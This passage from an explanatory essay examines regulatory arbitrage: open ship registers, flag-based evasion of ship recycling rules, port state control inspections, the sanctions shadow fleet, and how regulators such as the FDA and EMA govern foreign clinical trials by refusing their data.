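or about £33,400 a year. At the 30% corporation tax rate of the time, the company owed about £10,000, whether the ship had earned £100,000 or £10 million.

Britain gave up tax revenue to keep shipping offices and skills in the country. To qualify, a company had to manage its ships from Britain and commit to training seafarers, but the ships' flag was not the main condition. The United States may be next to loosen its rules. UNCTAD notes reports that the country is considering an international register in the US Virgin Islands.

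### How low the standards went

Reynolds (2000), in *The regulation of international shipping*, asks how far a flag state will enforce rules when its clients can leave for a less demanding one. Elizabeth DeSombre, a political scientist, argues in *Flagging Standards* (2006) that the result looks more like a race to the middle than a race to the bottom. New registers start with low standards to attract ships. Port inspectors, unions and commercial customers then put pressure on badly run ships, and the registers raise their standards to keep better clients, though not to the level of the old maritime countries. Those countries meanwhile relax their own rules.

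The large registers mostly fit her account. The International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' trade body, scores flag states on 19 criteria. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registers each had at most one negative mark. The scoring is generous, since a country gets credit for ratifying a treaty even if it enforces it badly. But Blueconomy describes Liberia's place on port inspectors' lists of good performers as a selling point, because owners want to avoid long inspections and delays.

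Panama offers a rough test of whether stricter rules drive owners away. It removed sanctioned ships from its register and set age limits, and Lloyd's List reported that its fleet shrank by only 1.9% in the year to the 2025 ranking. The much larger fall in 2026 coincided with the dispute with China, although Blueconomy says pressure for tighter controls on old and sanctioned ships contributed.

The race to the bottom continues among small registers. An owner who wants a lax flag needs only one country to offer it, even if standards are good on average. In 2000 an official at Cambodia's public works ministry told the trade magazine *Fairplay*, "We don't know or care who owns the ships." Cambodia closed its register to foreign ships about two years later, after French forces seized one carrying cocaine. Other small flags have grown rapidly since, and UNCTAD says some of this growth is reportedly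 linked to the shadow fleet, the old tankers that carry oil in defiance of sanctions.

The accident record also points to the worst flags rather than open registers in general. Butt and colleagues reviewed 15 years of losses and linked most accidents to older ships, general cargo carriers and a group of badly performing flags. That group did not match the union federation's list of flags of convenience. The figures do not prove that a bad flag causes accidents, because the owner of a worn-out ship has the most reason to choose such a flag. Accidents fell relative to the size of the world fleet even as open registers grew.

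### A new flag for the last voyage

The EU's Ship Recycling Regulation shows how easily owners can escape a rule that depends on a ship's flag. Since the end of 2018, large commercial ships flying an EU flag may be scrapped only at yards on a list approved by the European Commission. The rule is meant to keep them off the beaches of South Asia, where workers cut up grounded ships on the mud, often with little protection from falling steel or asbestos. By 2025 the list included yards in Europe and Türkiye but none in Bangladesh, India or Pakistan. Those three countries, China and Türkiye together have more than 95% of the world's recycling capacity, according to Schuler.

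The regulation misses many European-owned ships even while they are still trading. Owners in the main EU shipping countries controlled about 25% of world capacity at the start of 2025, while the main EU registers held only about 12%, according to totals calculated from UNCTAD's figures. The owner of a ship on an EU register can still change its flag before selling it for scrap.

Suppose a ship weighs 15,000 tonnes empty and a South Asian yard pays $150 a tonne more than an approved one. Keeping the EU flag would then cost the owner $2.25 million. Usually the owner sells the ship to a cash buyer, a dealer in old ships, who registers it for the last voyage with a country such as Comoros, Palau or Saint Kitts and Nevis. The new registration costs a tiny fraction of that amount. Threatening to bar the ship from European ports has no effect, because it will never carry cargo again and so V in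 the formula is zero.

This also makes evasion hard to count. Owners sell old ships for ordinary commercial reasons, and the ship is no longer registered in Europe when it reaches the beach.

Other rules depend on where the voyage starts. EU waste law bans the export of hazardous waste, including ships bound for scrap, to most developing countries, whatever flag the ship flies. In 2018 a Rotterdam court convicted the Dutch company Seatrade of sending old ships from European ports to be scrapped in South Asia. Prosecutors had to show that the company had decided to scrap the ships before they left, so an owner can avoid the ban by making the decision, or at least recording it, once the ship is at sea.

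A 2016 study for the European Commission by the consultancy Ecorys and others proposed a stronger remedy. Every ship calling at an EU port, whatever its flag, would need a recycling licence. The licence fees would build up in a fund, and the owner would get the money back if the ship was recycled at an approved yard. Because owners would pay throughout the ship's working life, changing its flag just before scrapping would save them nothing. The Commission decided in 2017 not to propose the licence at that stage.

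The Hong Kong Convention, a global treaty on ship recycling, came into force in June 2025. It binds both yards and ships, and its members include India, Bangladesh, Pakistan, Liberia and Panama. It doesn't ban beaching, so an owner who drops an EU flag can still get the price South Asian yards pay, but the yard must now meet minimum international standards.

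## Inspecting foreign ships in port

A shipowner can choose which country certifies a ship, but the ship still has to load and unload somewhere. Every country has authority over its own harbours and may inspect the foreign ships that enter them, which is usually called port state control. This makes access to a country's market depend on safety, because inspectors can hold an unsafe ship until its owner repairs it and can ban one that repeatedly fails inspection.

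### From the *Amoco Cadiz* to the Paris Memorandum

Governments had the power to inspect foreign ships in port long before most of them used it much. *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017) dates this power to a 1929 treaty on safety at sea. But a port that inspected strictly could lose traffic to a laxer port along the coast, and governments saw checking ships as the flag state's job.

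In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker under the Liberian flag, lost its steering and ran aground off Brittany, spilling about 220,000 tonnes of crude oil. Liberia had been responsible for certifying the ship, but the oil washed up in France. Earlier that month eight northern European countries had signed an agreement in The Hague to check foreign ships, mainly for poor working conditions. The spill created pressure for stronger measures, and in 1982 a larger group of European countries replaced that agreement with the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which also covered safety and pollution.

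Members of the Paris Memorandum use common criteria to choose which ships to inspect and share the results, so an owner gains less by switching ports. The memorandum is not a treaty and cannot legally bind its members, but the EU has made the memorandum's rules compulsory for EU member states through directives, starting in 1995. Other regions copied the arrangement, and nine regional agreements now exist. The US Coast Guard runs a separate system.

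### How an inspection works

Suppose a 20-year-old cargo ship flying the flag of Comoros is heading for Antwerp. Before it arrives, a European database gives it a risk score based on the ship's type and age, the records of its flag state, classification society and managing company, and what inspectors found on board over the past 36 months. A ship with five points or more is high-risk.

The score determines how often inspectors come. They must visit a high-risk ship if six months have passed since its last inspection in the region, a standard-risk ship after 12 months, and a low-risk ship after 36. Erratic navigation or a suspension by the classification society can trigger an extra visit.

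One or two inspectors usually go aboard. They first check the certificates and the ship's general condition, and stop there if all seems well. If they find clear grounds for doubt, such as an expired certificate, they carry out a more detailed inspection. High-risk ships and some older tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships get an expanded inspection, which covers 14 risk areas. The master must give 72 hours' notice of arrival, according to the Swedish Transport Agency's *Port state control*, so the crew has some time to fix obvious faults.

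Inspectors record each fault as a deficiency and set a deadline for repairing it. If the ship is too dangerous to sail, they detain it. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 16,474 inspections in 2025, of which 9,879 found at least one deficiency and 688, or 4.18%, led to detention. The detention rate was about 3% in 2019, and the inspectors' data show no particular type of fault that would explain the rise.

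One possible reason is that owners take more risks when business is good. *Economic Cycles and Regulatory Compliance* (Kokosalakis, Merika and Syriopoulos, 2026) found that detentions in Europe and Asia between 2010 and 2021 increased when freight rates were high. Owners may put off repairs then, or keep old ships trading instead of scrapping them. However, the study used monthly totals, which cannot show what any individual owner did.

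Detention alone costs a shipowner fairly little. RightShip's *The Inspection Iceberg* estimates that a detention takes 5.6 days on average and costs $15,000 a day, or $84,000. RightShip sells ship-vetting services, so it has a reason to stress the cost. With a 4% chance of detention, the expected cost of an inspection is about $3,400, plus repairs. A foreign flag can save an owner far more than that in a year.

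A ban is more serious, because the owner loses V, the value of the market. Under the EU rules, a ship whose flag has a poor record can lose access to every port in the region after its third detention within two or three years. The first ban lasts at least three months, and later ones last longer. Leaving port without making the repairs inspectors ordered can also lead to a ban. The Paris members imposed only 19 bans in 2025, although that was the most since before the pandemic.

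### Grading the flags

The Paris MoU also publishes a record for each flag, based on three years of inspections. It treats a 7% detention rate as normal and allows for chance. With N inspections, the two limits are

0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))

A flag goes on the black list if it has more detentions than the upper limit, on the white list if it has fewer than the lower limit, and on the grey list if it falls in between. Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025, so its limits were 369 and 433 detentions. Inspectors detained its ships 338 times, which put Panama on the white list.

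The table gives the results for several flags. The detention rates are calculated from the Paris MoU totals.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
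| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

Panama's rate is well above the overall average of about 4%, so the white list is not very exclusive. It includes forty flags, compared with only ten on the black list. The lists also partly reinforce themselves, because a flag's bad record raises its ships' risk scores, and inspectors then visit those ships more often and look harder.

Even so, the lists help explain DeSombre's race to the middle. If a register drops off the white list, its ships no longer qualify as low-risk and may be inspected every year instead of every three years, so owners of well-run ships may leave for a stricter flag.

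### Ships whose flag state never signed

The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, which came into force in 2013, largely stops flag states from protecting their shipowners by refusing to ratify it. Countries that ratify it must ensure that ships from countries that haven't ratified it receive "no more favourable treatment" than ships from countries that have. Earlier treaties on safety and pollution contain similar clauses.

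A ship from a country that has ratified the convention carries a labour certificate, which inspectors normally accept unless they see signs of trouble. A ship from any other country has no such certificate, so inspectors can go straight to checking the crew's contracts, hours of rest, food and cabins. Its owner has to meet the same standard and may face a longer inspection. The United States has not ratified the convention, but its Coast Guard offers American ships a voluntary certificate to help them avoid delays in foreign ports.

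The convention's minimum standards are well below the pay and conditions on a Norwegian or German national register. Inspectors can detain a ship if its owner hasn't paid the crew, but not if the owner pays them Philippine wages as agreed. During a three-month campaign on wages and employment contracts in 2024, the Paris MoU members checked 3,863 ships and detained 30 over these issues. The low number may mean that most owners comply, or that inspectors struggle to detect false pay records during a short visit.

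### Double hulls

Port states can also impose rules that no treaty yet contains. In 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil. Although the ship flew the American flag, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 applied to tankers of any flag that carried oil to American ports. New tankers needed a double hull, a second layer of steel that can keep the oil in if a collision or a rock breaks the first. Older single-hull tankers had to leave the American trade by deadlines that depended on their age and size, the last of which was in 2015.

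The United States was the world's largest oil importer, so few owners of large tankers wanted to give up access to it. An owner ordering a ship that will last 25 years also can't know where it will trade, and the hull can't be changed from port to port, which is an example of what Bradford calls non-divisibility. In 1992 the International Maritime Organization adopted its own double-hull rule for new tankers.

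Owners could more easily divide their existing tankers, sending double-hulled ships to America and leaving single-hulled ones on other routes. In December 1999 the *Erika*, a 25-year-old single-hull tanker under the Maltese flag, broke up off Brittany. Three years later the *Prestige*, a single-hull tanker under the Bahamian flag, sank off Spain with a cargo of heavy fuel oil. The EU set a timetable for removing single-hull tankers from its ports after the *Erika* accident, and shortened it after the *Prestige* sank. From October 2003 it closed its ports to single-hull tankers carrying heavy fuel oil, whatever their flag. The International Maritime Organization sped up its worldwide phase-out after each accident, partly to avoid a split between European and global rules.

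The *Prestige* also exposed a gap in this approach. It had loaded oil in Russia and in Latvia, which was not yet in the EU, and was heading for Singapore, so a ban on entering EU ports would not have stopped the voyage. Only a rule covering tankers everywhere could have done that, and the threat of separate European rules helped produce one. Until it took full effect, single-hull tankers could keep serving markets with looser rules. One of them, the *Hebei Spirit*, spilled more than 10,000 tonnes of oil off South Korea in 2007.

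Port states clearly changed how owners build tankers, but it is less certain how much oil the new double hulls kept out of the sea. Large spills from tankers fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s, but more than half of that decline came before double hulls were common.

### Whether inspections prevent accidents

Researchers have found it difficult to measure how many accidents port inspections prevent. Mejia, Cariou and Wolff (2010) point out in *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* that the accidents an inspection prevented are hard to identify. Casualty records are also poor, and it is hard to connect the cause of an accident with what an inspector saw months earlier.

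Knapp (2007), in *The Econometrics of Maritime Safety*, tried to solve this problem by combining data on 183,000 inspections and about 11,000 shipping casualties, mostly from 1999 to 2004. In her first model, each inspection lowered the probability of a very serious casualty, such as the loss of the ship, by about 5%. The effect varied by ship, and her worked example was an unusually risky one, a 15-year-old Belize-flagged cargo ship.

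The same model showed no such benefit for less severe accidents. Ships that European or American inspectors had visited more often had slightly more of these accidents. Inspectors choose risky ships, which could make inspections look useless or harmful when they are not. Some of the ships that Knapp counted as uninspected may have been inspected in Asia, because she did not receive data from the Tokyo Memorandum, the main Asian agreement.

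Another bias could work in the opposite direction. A ship that sinks in 2000 can't be inspected in 2001, so unless a model fully allows for this, ships with many inspections will look safer simply because they stayed afloat long enough to receive them. This bias would most affect results for the worst accidents, which are the ones for which Knapp found an effect.

Knapp then compared ships that had casualties with ships of similar type, age and size that did not, which should give a fairer estimate. For very serious casualties, only inspections under the Latin American agreement still had a significant effect. For lesser accidents, inspections in several regions appeared to help, which reversed the pattern in the first model. Her results are consistent with inspections preventing some accidents, but the 5% figure is too unreliable to use as an estimate of how many they prevent.

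She also found that 2,321 ships had a casualty within six months of an inspection. Inspectors had found nothing wrong on 1,215 of these ships and had detained only 162. Some of the accidents must have had causes no inspector could have seen, such as bad weather or a tired officer's mistake.

There is better evidence that owners repair the faults inspectors find. In *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff studied 4,080 Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001, including 874 repeat visits. Ships had 63% fewer deficiencies at the next inspection. Some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway, because a ship in unusually bad condition at one visit is likely to be closer to average at the next. But an owner has an obvious reason to fix a broken fire door when an inspector lists it and threatens to detain the ship.

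Inspectors also miss many of the ships that go on to have accidents. *Predicting inspection outcomes and evaluating port state control targeting using random forests* (Knapp and van de Velden, 2024) used data on 790,000 inspections and 50,000 incidents. Over 70% of ships that had serious or very serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not been inspected, and only 2.5% had been detained. According to the trade newspaper TradeWinds, those 70% had not been inspected in the year of the incident.

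This finding concerns which ships inspectors choose, not what an inspection achieves. In Europe, low-risk ships can go three years without an inspection, so many ships without accidents also went uninspected in those years. If the share was also 70% among ships without accidents, the authorities were choosing no better than chance. The pandemic also reduced inspections under the Paris MoU from about 17,900 in 2019 to 13,200 in 2020. Knapp told TradeWinds that authorities rely too much on flags and past detentions, and that a ship's size and age and its owner's years in business are better guides. A follow-up study suggested that better models could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss.

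Past detentions do give some warning of later losses, however. Nordic marine insurers found in 2018 that smaller ships detained in the previous three years were seven to nine times more likely to become total losses. That helps insurers set premiums, but it does not show that detention made the ships safer.

### Strict ports and lax ports

Countries that share the same rules still differ in how strictly they inspect ships. Graziano and colleagues examined 32,206 inspections in 25 European countries in 2014 and 2015. One country detained 11.8% of the ships it inspected, and two detained none. Since some ports attract worse ships than others, the researchers adjusted for each ship's type, age and flag and for the type of inspection. Inspectors in the most lenient country were still 48.5 percentage points less likely to report at least one deficiency than inspectors in the strictest.

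Part of the difference may come from staffing. Lone inspectors detained 1.7% of ships, while teams of three or more detained 13.8%. A larger team can check more of a ship in the same time, though an authority may also send more people to ships it already suspects.

Researchers disagree about how much the port matters compared with the ship. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2009), in *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections*, studied 26,515 inspections around the Indian Ocean and attributed most of the differences between countries to the ships that called at their ports. Knapp and Franses (2006), in *The Global View on Port State Control*, compared several regional agreements and attributed the differences mainly to the port states and how they treat deficiencies. In the European results, the ships' characteristics explained more of the variation than the country did, but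 differences between countries remained after accounting for them.

Owners can exploit these gaps by port-shopping, or sending their worst ships to the most lenient ports. Regional differences are large enough to make this worthwhile. TradeWinds reported that detention rates in 2023 ranged from 0.61% under the Latin American agreement to more than 4% under the Tokyo Memorandum. The US Coast Guard's *PSC Annual Report 2023* (2024) gives 1.22% for American ports. These figures don't identify the easiest ports, because a low rate can mean lax inspectors or good ships. But Knapp warned that strict enforcement in Europe and the United States pushes some of the riskiest ships into the Indian Ocean.

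### Tankers that stay away

Port inspectors have little power over ships that never enter their ports. A tanker can load crude oil at a Russian terminal in the Baltic, pass Denmark and France, and unload in India. It comes close enough to damage their coasts but never needs to call at an EU port, so V is zero for its owner. The Paris members also no longer have a partner at the loading port, because they suspended Russia in May 2022.

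Western sanctions greatly enlarged this trade. In December 2022 the G7 countries and the EU barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude oil sold for more than $60 a barrel. The ban gave them leverage because most of the world's tankers relied on Western insurers. Traders responded by buying old tankers and insuring them elsewhere, often registering them in countries with lax checks. The sanctions raised the cost of moving Russian oil, but they also put many old ships beyond the reach of the insurers and inspectors who had helped keep them in repair.

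Estimates of this shadow fleet from 2024 and 2025 ranged from about 600 tankers to about 1,400, depending largely on whether they included ships that carried Iranian and Venezuelan oil. By December 2025 the EU had placed almost 600 ships on its sanctions list, which bars them from EU ports and from European shipping services. The port ban has little effect on owners who already avoid Europe, but the listing can still hurt them indirectly, because larger registers such as Panama's have removed sanctioned ships.

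Some of those ships then sail under a false flag. The owner may forge the papers of a real register or buy papers from a fake one that exists only as a website. The Paris MoU leadership says that false flags and fraudulent certificates are a growing problem, and that its normal inspection system does not cover substandard ships that pass through members' waters without stopping.

A false flag also leaves a ship without a nationality, so foreign warships may board it. In April 2025 Estonia stopped the *Kiwala*, a sanctioned tanker heading for a Russian port, because it doubted the ship's flag. Inspectors found 40 deficiencies, and Estonia held the ship for about two weeks until the crew had dealt with them. The following month Estonia tried to stop another tanker, the *Jaguar*. A Russian fighter jet entered Estonian airspace during the attempt, and the tanker continued to Russia.

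Denmark has tried to extend port inspections instead. In February 2025 it announced more checks on tankers that anchor off Skagen, at its northern tip, where many of them stop before or after passing through the Danish straits. But a captain who wants to avoid a check can sail past without anchoring, since ships have a right of passage through those waters. The United States has gone furthest. In December 2025 American forces seized the *Skipper*, a tanker carrying Venezuelan oil. Guyana said the ship was flying its flag without permission.

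## Clinical trials abroad and the power to refuse their data

The United States is the most profitable market for new medicines, so few drug companies can ignore it the way a tanker owner can ignore European ports. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a drug before a company can sell it there, and it bases its decision mainly on clinical trials, in which researchers test the drug on people. The company, known as the sponsor, may run those trials in other countries. The FDA usually can't stop a trial in Peru or Poland, but it can refuse to count the results. This power is a market-access hook, like California's rule on eggs.

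### Why sponsors test drugs abroad

Phase 1 trials usually give a drug to a small group of healthy volunteers to check its safety and find a dose. Phase 2 trials test whether it works in patients, and Phase 3 trials repeat the test in a larger group.

Sponsors run large, late-stage trials abroad mainly because sites are cheaper and more patients are available. *Ethical and Scientific Implications of the Globalization of Clinical Research* (Glickman et al., 2009) reported that a first-rate Indian hospital charged less than a tenth as much per patient as a second-tier American one. Sponsors also want patients who haven't already taken other drugs for the same disease, because earlier treatment can make the results harder to interpret. Such patients are easier to find in countries where fewer people can afford treatment. According to FDA figures in Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials*, their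 availability can help Chinese sites enrol patients two to three times faster than American sites. Some governments also require a local trial before they approve a drug.

Rules and speed matter more in Phase 1. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews the trial and the sponsor notifies the national regulator, which doesn't examine the data first. According to Mondaq, sponsors can give the first dose within five or six weeks. They can also claim a 43.5% tax rebate on research spending.

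Glickman and colleagues found that 157 of the 509 Phase 3 trials that the 20 largest American drug companies were running in late 2007 took place entirely outside the United States. The companies would have run many of these trials abroad even if every country had the same rules, so the number of foreign trials is weak evidence of how many sponsors were escaping regulation.

### With or without an American application

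Before anyone in the United States can take an unapproved drug in a trial, the sponsor must file an Investigational New Drug application (IND) describing the trial plan, the researchers and the protections for participants. The FDA has 30 days to review it and can put the trial on hold. Legally, the IND is an exemption from a federal ban on shipping unapproved drugs between states. That ban doesn't cover a trial run wholly abroad, so the sponsor doesn't need an IND.

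Many sponsors file an investigational new drug application (IND) for foreign sites even though they don't have to. A large trial often follows one plan in several countries, and a sponsor that knows the FDA's view of the plan is less likely to waste money on it. If the sponsor doesn't file, the FDA may learn of the trial only years later, when the results arrive with an application to sell the drug or to start another trial in the United States. The agency estimated in 2008 that sponsors ran about 575 foreign trials a year without an IND, or 15% of all trials meant to support an application for approval. It based this rough estimate on drugs approved in the late 1990s.

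The FDA accepts results from a foreign trial run without an investigational new drug application (IND) on two main conditions. The trial must have followed good clinical practice, an international standard for running trials and recording their results, which includes informed consent and approval by an independent ethics committee before the trial starts. The FDA must also be able to check the data by visiting the site if it needs to. The sponsor has to explain how it monitored the trial, how researchers obtained consent and what they paid participants.

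If the whole application rests on foreign data, the sponsor must also show that the results apply to American patients and medical practice. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Foreign Clinical Trials Under Scrutiny*, FDA deputy commissioner Murray Lumpkin listed some ways foreign patients might differ from American ones, including their other illnesses and medicines, diet and herbal remedies.

When a trial doesn't meet the conditions, the sponsor can't use it as evidence that the drug works. The sponsor must still submit the results, and the FDA examines them for signs of danger. Otherwise a sponsor could withhold bad results on the grounds that its trial had broken the rules.

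### From Helsinki to good clinical practice

From 1975 until 2008, the FDA required these trials to follow either the Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of research ethics by the World Medical Association, or the host country's law, whichever protected participants more. The association revised the declaration several times, but the FDA stayed with the 1989 version, partly because it saw later changes as an attack on the use of placebos, according to FDA Law Blog's *Fighting Back Against “The Constant Gardener” Perception* (2008).

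The 2000 version of the Declaration of Helsinki called for researchers to test a new treatment against the best existing one and to use a placebo only where no proven treatment existed. It also called for every participant to get the best treatment the study had identified once the study was over.

Regulators had a scientific reason to want placebos. If a new drug and an old one perform equally well, both may have worked, or both may have failed in that group of patients. A comparison with a placebo is clearer and often needs fewer people, but patients in the placebo group go without an existing treatment. In 2001 the American company Discovery Laboratories planned a trial in Latin America that would give a placebo to about half of 650 premature babies with a dangerous lung condition, although doctors already had effective drugs for it. The company changed the design after the consumer group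 Public Citizen publicised the plan.

FDA's *Human Subject Protection* (2008), a rule that took effect that October, dropped the Declaration of Helsinki and required good clinical practice instead. Public Citizen's *Letter Urging FDA Not to Undermine the Declaration of Helsinki* had argued that the new standard was mostly procedural. Regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan had negotiated it, with almost no input from consumers or developing countries. The standard did not address conflicts of interest or require researchers to publish their results. Public Citizen saw no reason why the FDA couldn't require both. It also objected that, without the clause on local law, the agency might accept data that a company had collected illegally in the host country.

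The FDA replied that other American regulations dealt with conflicts of interest and that host countries could enforce their own laws. It also pointed out that it had never required trials in the United States to follow the declaration.

The critics had a point about the text, since even the 1989 version said that every patient, including those in a control group, should be assured of the best proven treatment. The FDA had never treated this as a ban on placebos, but the new rule removed a sentence that participants' advocates could cite. But it also spelled out that an ethics committee must approve each trial, and it required more evidence that sponsors had monitored the work. Seven companies consulted by the FDA said they already followed good clinical practice, so most sponsors probably changed little.

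With the switch, the FDA loosened part of an ethical condition on foreign trials but made it easier to check whether sponsors had met the rest, so the change was not a rollback. The old requirement applied only to foreign trials and therefore gave sponsors no reason to move trials out of the United States.

### How often inspectors visit

The most detailed count of the foreign trials behind American approvals is in *Challenges to FDA’s Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department. The office examined 121 applications that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008. Of these, 97 (80%) contained data from foreign trials, and ten relied on foreign data alone.

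Sponsors enrolled 78% of all participants abroad. One trial in Sweden, with almost 83,000 participants, accounts for a large part of that figure. Excluding applications for vaccines and other biological products, the foreign share was 57%. More than half of the foreign participants were in Western Europe, so most of this research took place in countries with strong regulators.

The FDA inspected very few sites anywhere.

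| | American sites | Foreign sites |
|---|---|---|
| Trial sites | 5,459 | 6,485 |
| Inspections | 102 | 45 |
| Share inspected | 1.9% | 0.7% |

An American site was therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be inspected. Press accounts have used a much larger figure, 16 times, which also appears in the inspector general's findings. It comes from a statistical model that counted each country in a trial once, however many sites it had there. If a trial had 40 sites in the United States and two in Chile, inspectors choosing sites at random would be much more likely to visit at least one American site than a Chilean one. The 16 is also a ratio of odds, which differs from a ratio of probabilities when inspections are common.

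The 0.7% inspection rate understates the FDA's power over companies. The agency inspected at least one site for almost every new drug application, and it favoured sites with many participants. A sponsor therefore had to expect an inspection somewhere, and could lose an important part of its data if inspectors found fraud there. Participants at any one clinic abroad had much less protection. The trials enrolled more than 13,600 people in Peru, the fourth-largest number of any country, but the FDA inspected no sites there.

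An inspection cost about $40,000, so visiting every foreign site in that year's applications would have cost about $260 million. Inspectors usually had a week for a foreign trip, including travel, and needed visas and translators.

Most inspections also happened after the trial had ended, because the FDA chose sites once it had the application. If the sponsor hadn't filed an IND, the agency might not have known about the trial while people were taking the drug. FDA reviewers told the inspector general that sponsors were running more early trials abroad without INDs. Early trials can be riskier, because few people have taken the drug. Most drugs that enter Phase 1 never reach the market, and a sponsor that abandons a drug may never need to send the FDA anything.

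### Refusing the data

A single inspection can put hundreds of medicines at risk of suspension. To sell a generic medicine in Europe, a company must show that the generic delivers the same amount of drug into the blood as the original. Contract laboratories in India run many of the studies that test this, using healthy volunteers. In 2014 French inspectors found that staff at GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad had manipulated heart tracings in all nine studies they examined. The European Medicines Agency reviewed more than 1,000 versions of medicines that GVK had tested and in 2015 recommended suspending about 700 of them. The remaining 300 or so had enough supporting data from elsewhere.

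The agency recommended the suspensions because, after the discovery about the heart tracings, it could no longer trust the laboratory's other records. The tracings did not measure how much drug reached the blood, and the agency had no evidence that any of the medicines was harmful or ineffective. India called off planned trade talks with the EU in protest, but the suspensions went ahead.

Something similar happened with Synapse Labs in Pune after Spanish inspectors found irregularities in its study data. Companies had used Synapse to test more than 400 medicines for the European market. In December 2023 the European Medicines Agency found adequate data from other sources for only about 35 of them and recommended suspending the rest. The European Commission made the suspensions binding in 2024.

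Generic companies probably hired these laboratories for their low prices, and nothing suggests they wanted to escape European rules. The cases still show that a regulator can enforce a standard abroad by refusing data. One laboratory worked for many companies, so one inspection affected hundreds of products. But many of the medicines had already been on sale for years, and national authorities could delay a suspension when patients had no good alternative.

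The FDA's handling of sintilimab, a cancer drug from the Chinese company Innovent, also depended on what other treatments were available. Innovent and its American partner Eli Lilly applied for approval based on a trial of 397 lung cancer patients, all in China, that compared sintilimab plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone. By then, American doctors were routinely giving such patients a similar drug that had already been shown to lengthen life. The trial mainly measured the time until the cancer grew or the patient died, and improvement on that measure is weaker evidence of benefit than longer survival.

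In February 2022 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should run another trial before approval. The agency rejected the application the next month and recommended a trial in several countries comparing the drug with the existing treatment. Lilly had promised to undercut its rivals' prices, so the decision may have kept a cheaper drug from American patients.

In October 2023 the FDA approved toripalimab, a Chinese drug of the same type, for a rare cancer of the upper throat. Its main trial took place in mainland China, Taiwan and Singapore, where the disease is much more common than in the United States. The FDA had not approved any other drug of this type for the disease. Pandemic travel restrictions had delayed the decision by keeping FDA inspectors out of China. The chance of losing the market, p in the earlier formula, was higher for sintilimab because American patients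 already had good substitutes.

### A vaccine trial on St Kitts

A sponsor can also ignore the FDA and hope to deal with it later. William Halford, a microbiologist at Southern Illinois University, had developed a live herpes vaccine and co-founded a company, Rational Vaccines, to sell it. In 2016 he injected about 20 people with it on the Caribbean island of St Kitts. Most were Americans who had flown there for the trial. He had no IND or ethics committee approval. The island's government said nobody had told it about the trial.

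*Kaiser Health News* revealed the story in August 2017, two months after Halford died. Some participants complained of side effects, and three sued the company. The company's backers had criticised the FDA's process as too slow, so this is a clearer case of regulatory arbitrage than most foreign trials. American rules very probably caused the move, and the participants lost the safeguards they would have had at home.

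Under its own rules, the FDA could not have accepted the trial as evidence that the vaccine worked, because no ethics committee had reviewed the trial. This did not deter Halford, who used private money and so had no public grant that depended on his compliance. Investors including the billionaire Peter Thiel put millions of dollars into the company after the trial. Rational Vaccines later said it would seek regulators' permission for future trials. The FDA's power to refuse the data may have affected what the company did next, but it did not protect the people Halford had already injected. They had travelled for an experiment, much as other patients travel to clinics that sell unapproved treatments.

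### Pfizer in Kano

Refusing data also came too late to protect children in northern Nigeria. In 1996 the city of Kano had a severe epidemic of bacterial meningitis, an infection of the lining of the brain. Pfizer, the American drug company, set up a trial at the city's infectious diseases hospital. Its doctors treated about 100 children with Trovan, a new antibiotic, and about 100 with ceftriaxone, an established one. Five children died in the Trovan group and six in the ceftriaxone group. Others survived with damage such as deafness, blindness or paralysis.

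The death rate was low for such an epidemic, and meningitis itself causes these disabilities, so the figures don't show that Trovan harmed the children. The strongest complaints were about how Pfizer ran the trial. Families said nobody had told them that the trial was an experiment or that Doctors Without Borders was offering standard treatment free at the same hospital. They also claimed Pfizer had given the comparison group too little ceftriaxone. Pfizer denied wrongdoing and said parents had consented verbally. A letter approving the trial came from an ethics committee that, according to the hospital's medical director, did not exist at the time.

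Pfizer probably went to Kano more to find patients than to escape American rules, since epidemics of this kind are very rare in the United States. But the trial took place in a hospital with little independent oversight, and the FDA's requirement to follow the Declaration of Helsinki, or local law where it was stricter, did not ensure a proper ethics review. The agency approved Trovan for adults in 1997 but never for children, and restricted its use in 1999 after reports of liver damage.

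In 2001 the families sued Pfizer in American courts under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over violations of international law. A federal judge dismissed the case, but in January 2009 an appeals court revived it two to one, ruling that international law forbids medical experiments on people who have not consented. That July Pfizer agreed to a $75 million settlement with Kano state, including up to $35 million for the participants. It settled the American suits in 2011, and the first four families received $175,000 each, 15 years after the clinical trial.

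In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled in another case, *Kiobel*, that the statute generally doesn't cover conduct in other countries, which made it much harder for later families to sue this way.

### India tightens its rules

Countries that host trials can also lose them by tightening their rules. India became more attractive to foreign sponsors in 2005, when it let them run Phase 2 and 3 trials there at the same time as elsewhere. A series of scandals followed. In one study of vaccines against human papillomavirus, a cause of cervical cancer, hostel wardens signed consent forms for many of the girls. In 2013 the government told India's Supreme Court that 2,644 people had died during trials of 475 drugs between 2005 and 2012, and it attributed 80 of those deaths to the trials. Many of the others who died were seriously ill and might have died anyway.

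The government tightened the rules in early 2013. Sponsors had to pay for treating participants' injuries and compensate them for harm from the trial, even when the harm came from the drug failing to work. Ethics committees had to register with the regulator. Later that year, after a Supreme Court order, researchers also had to film participants giving consent.

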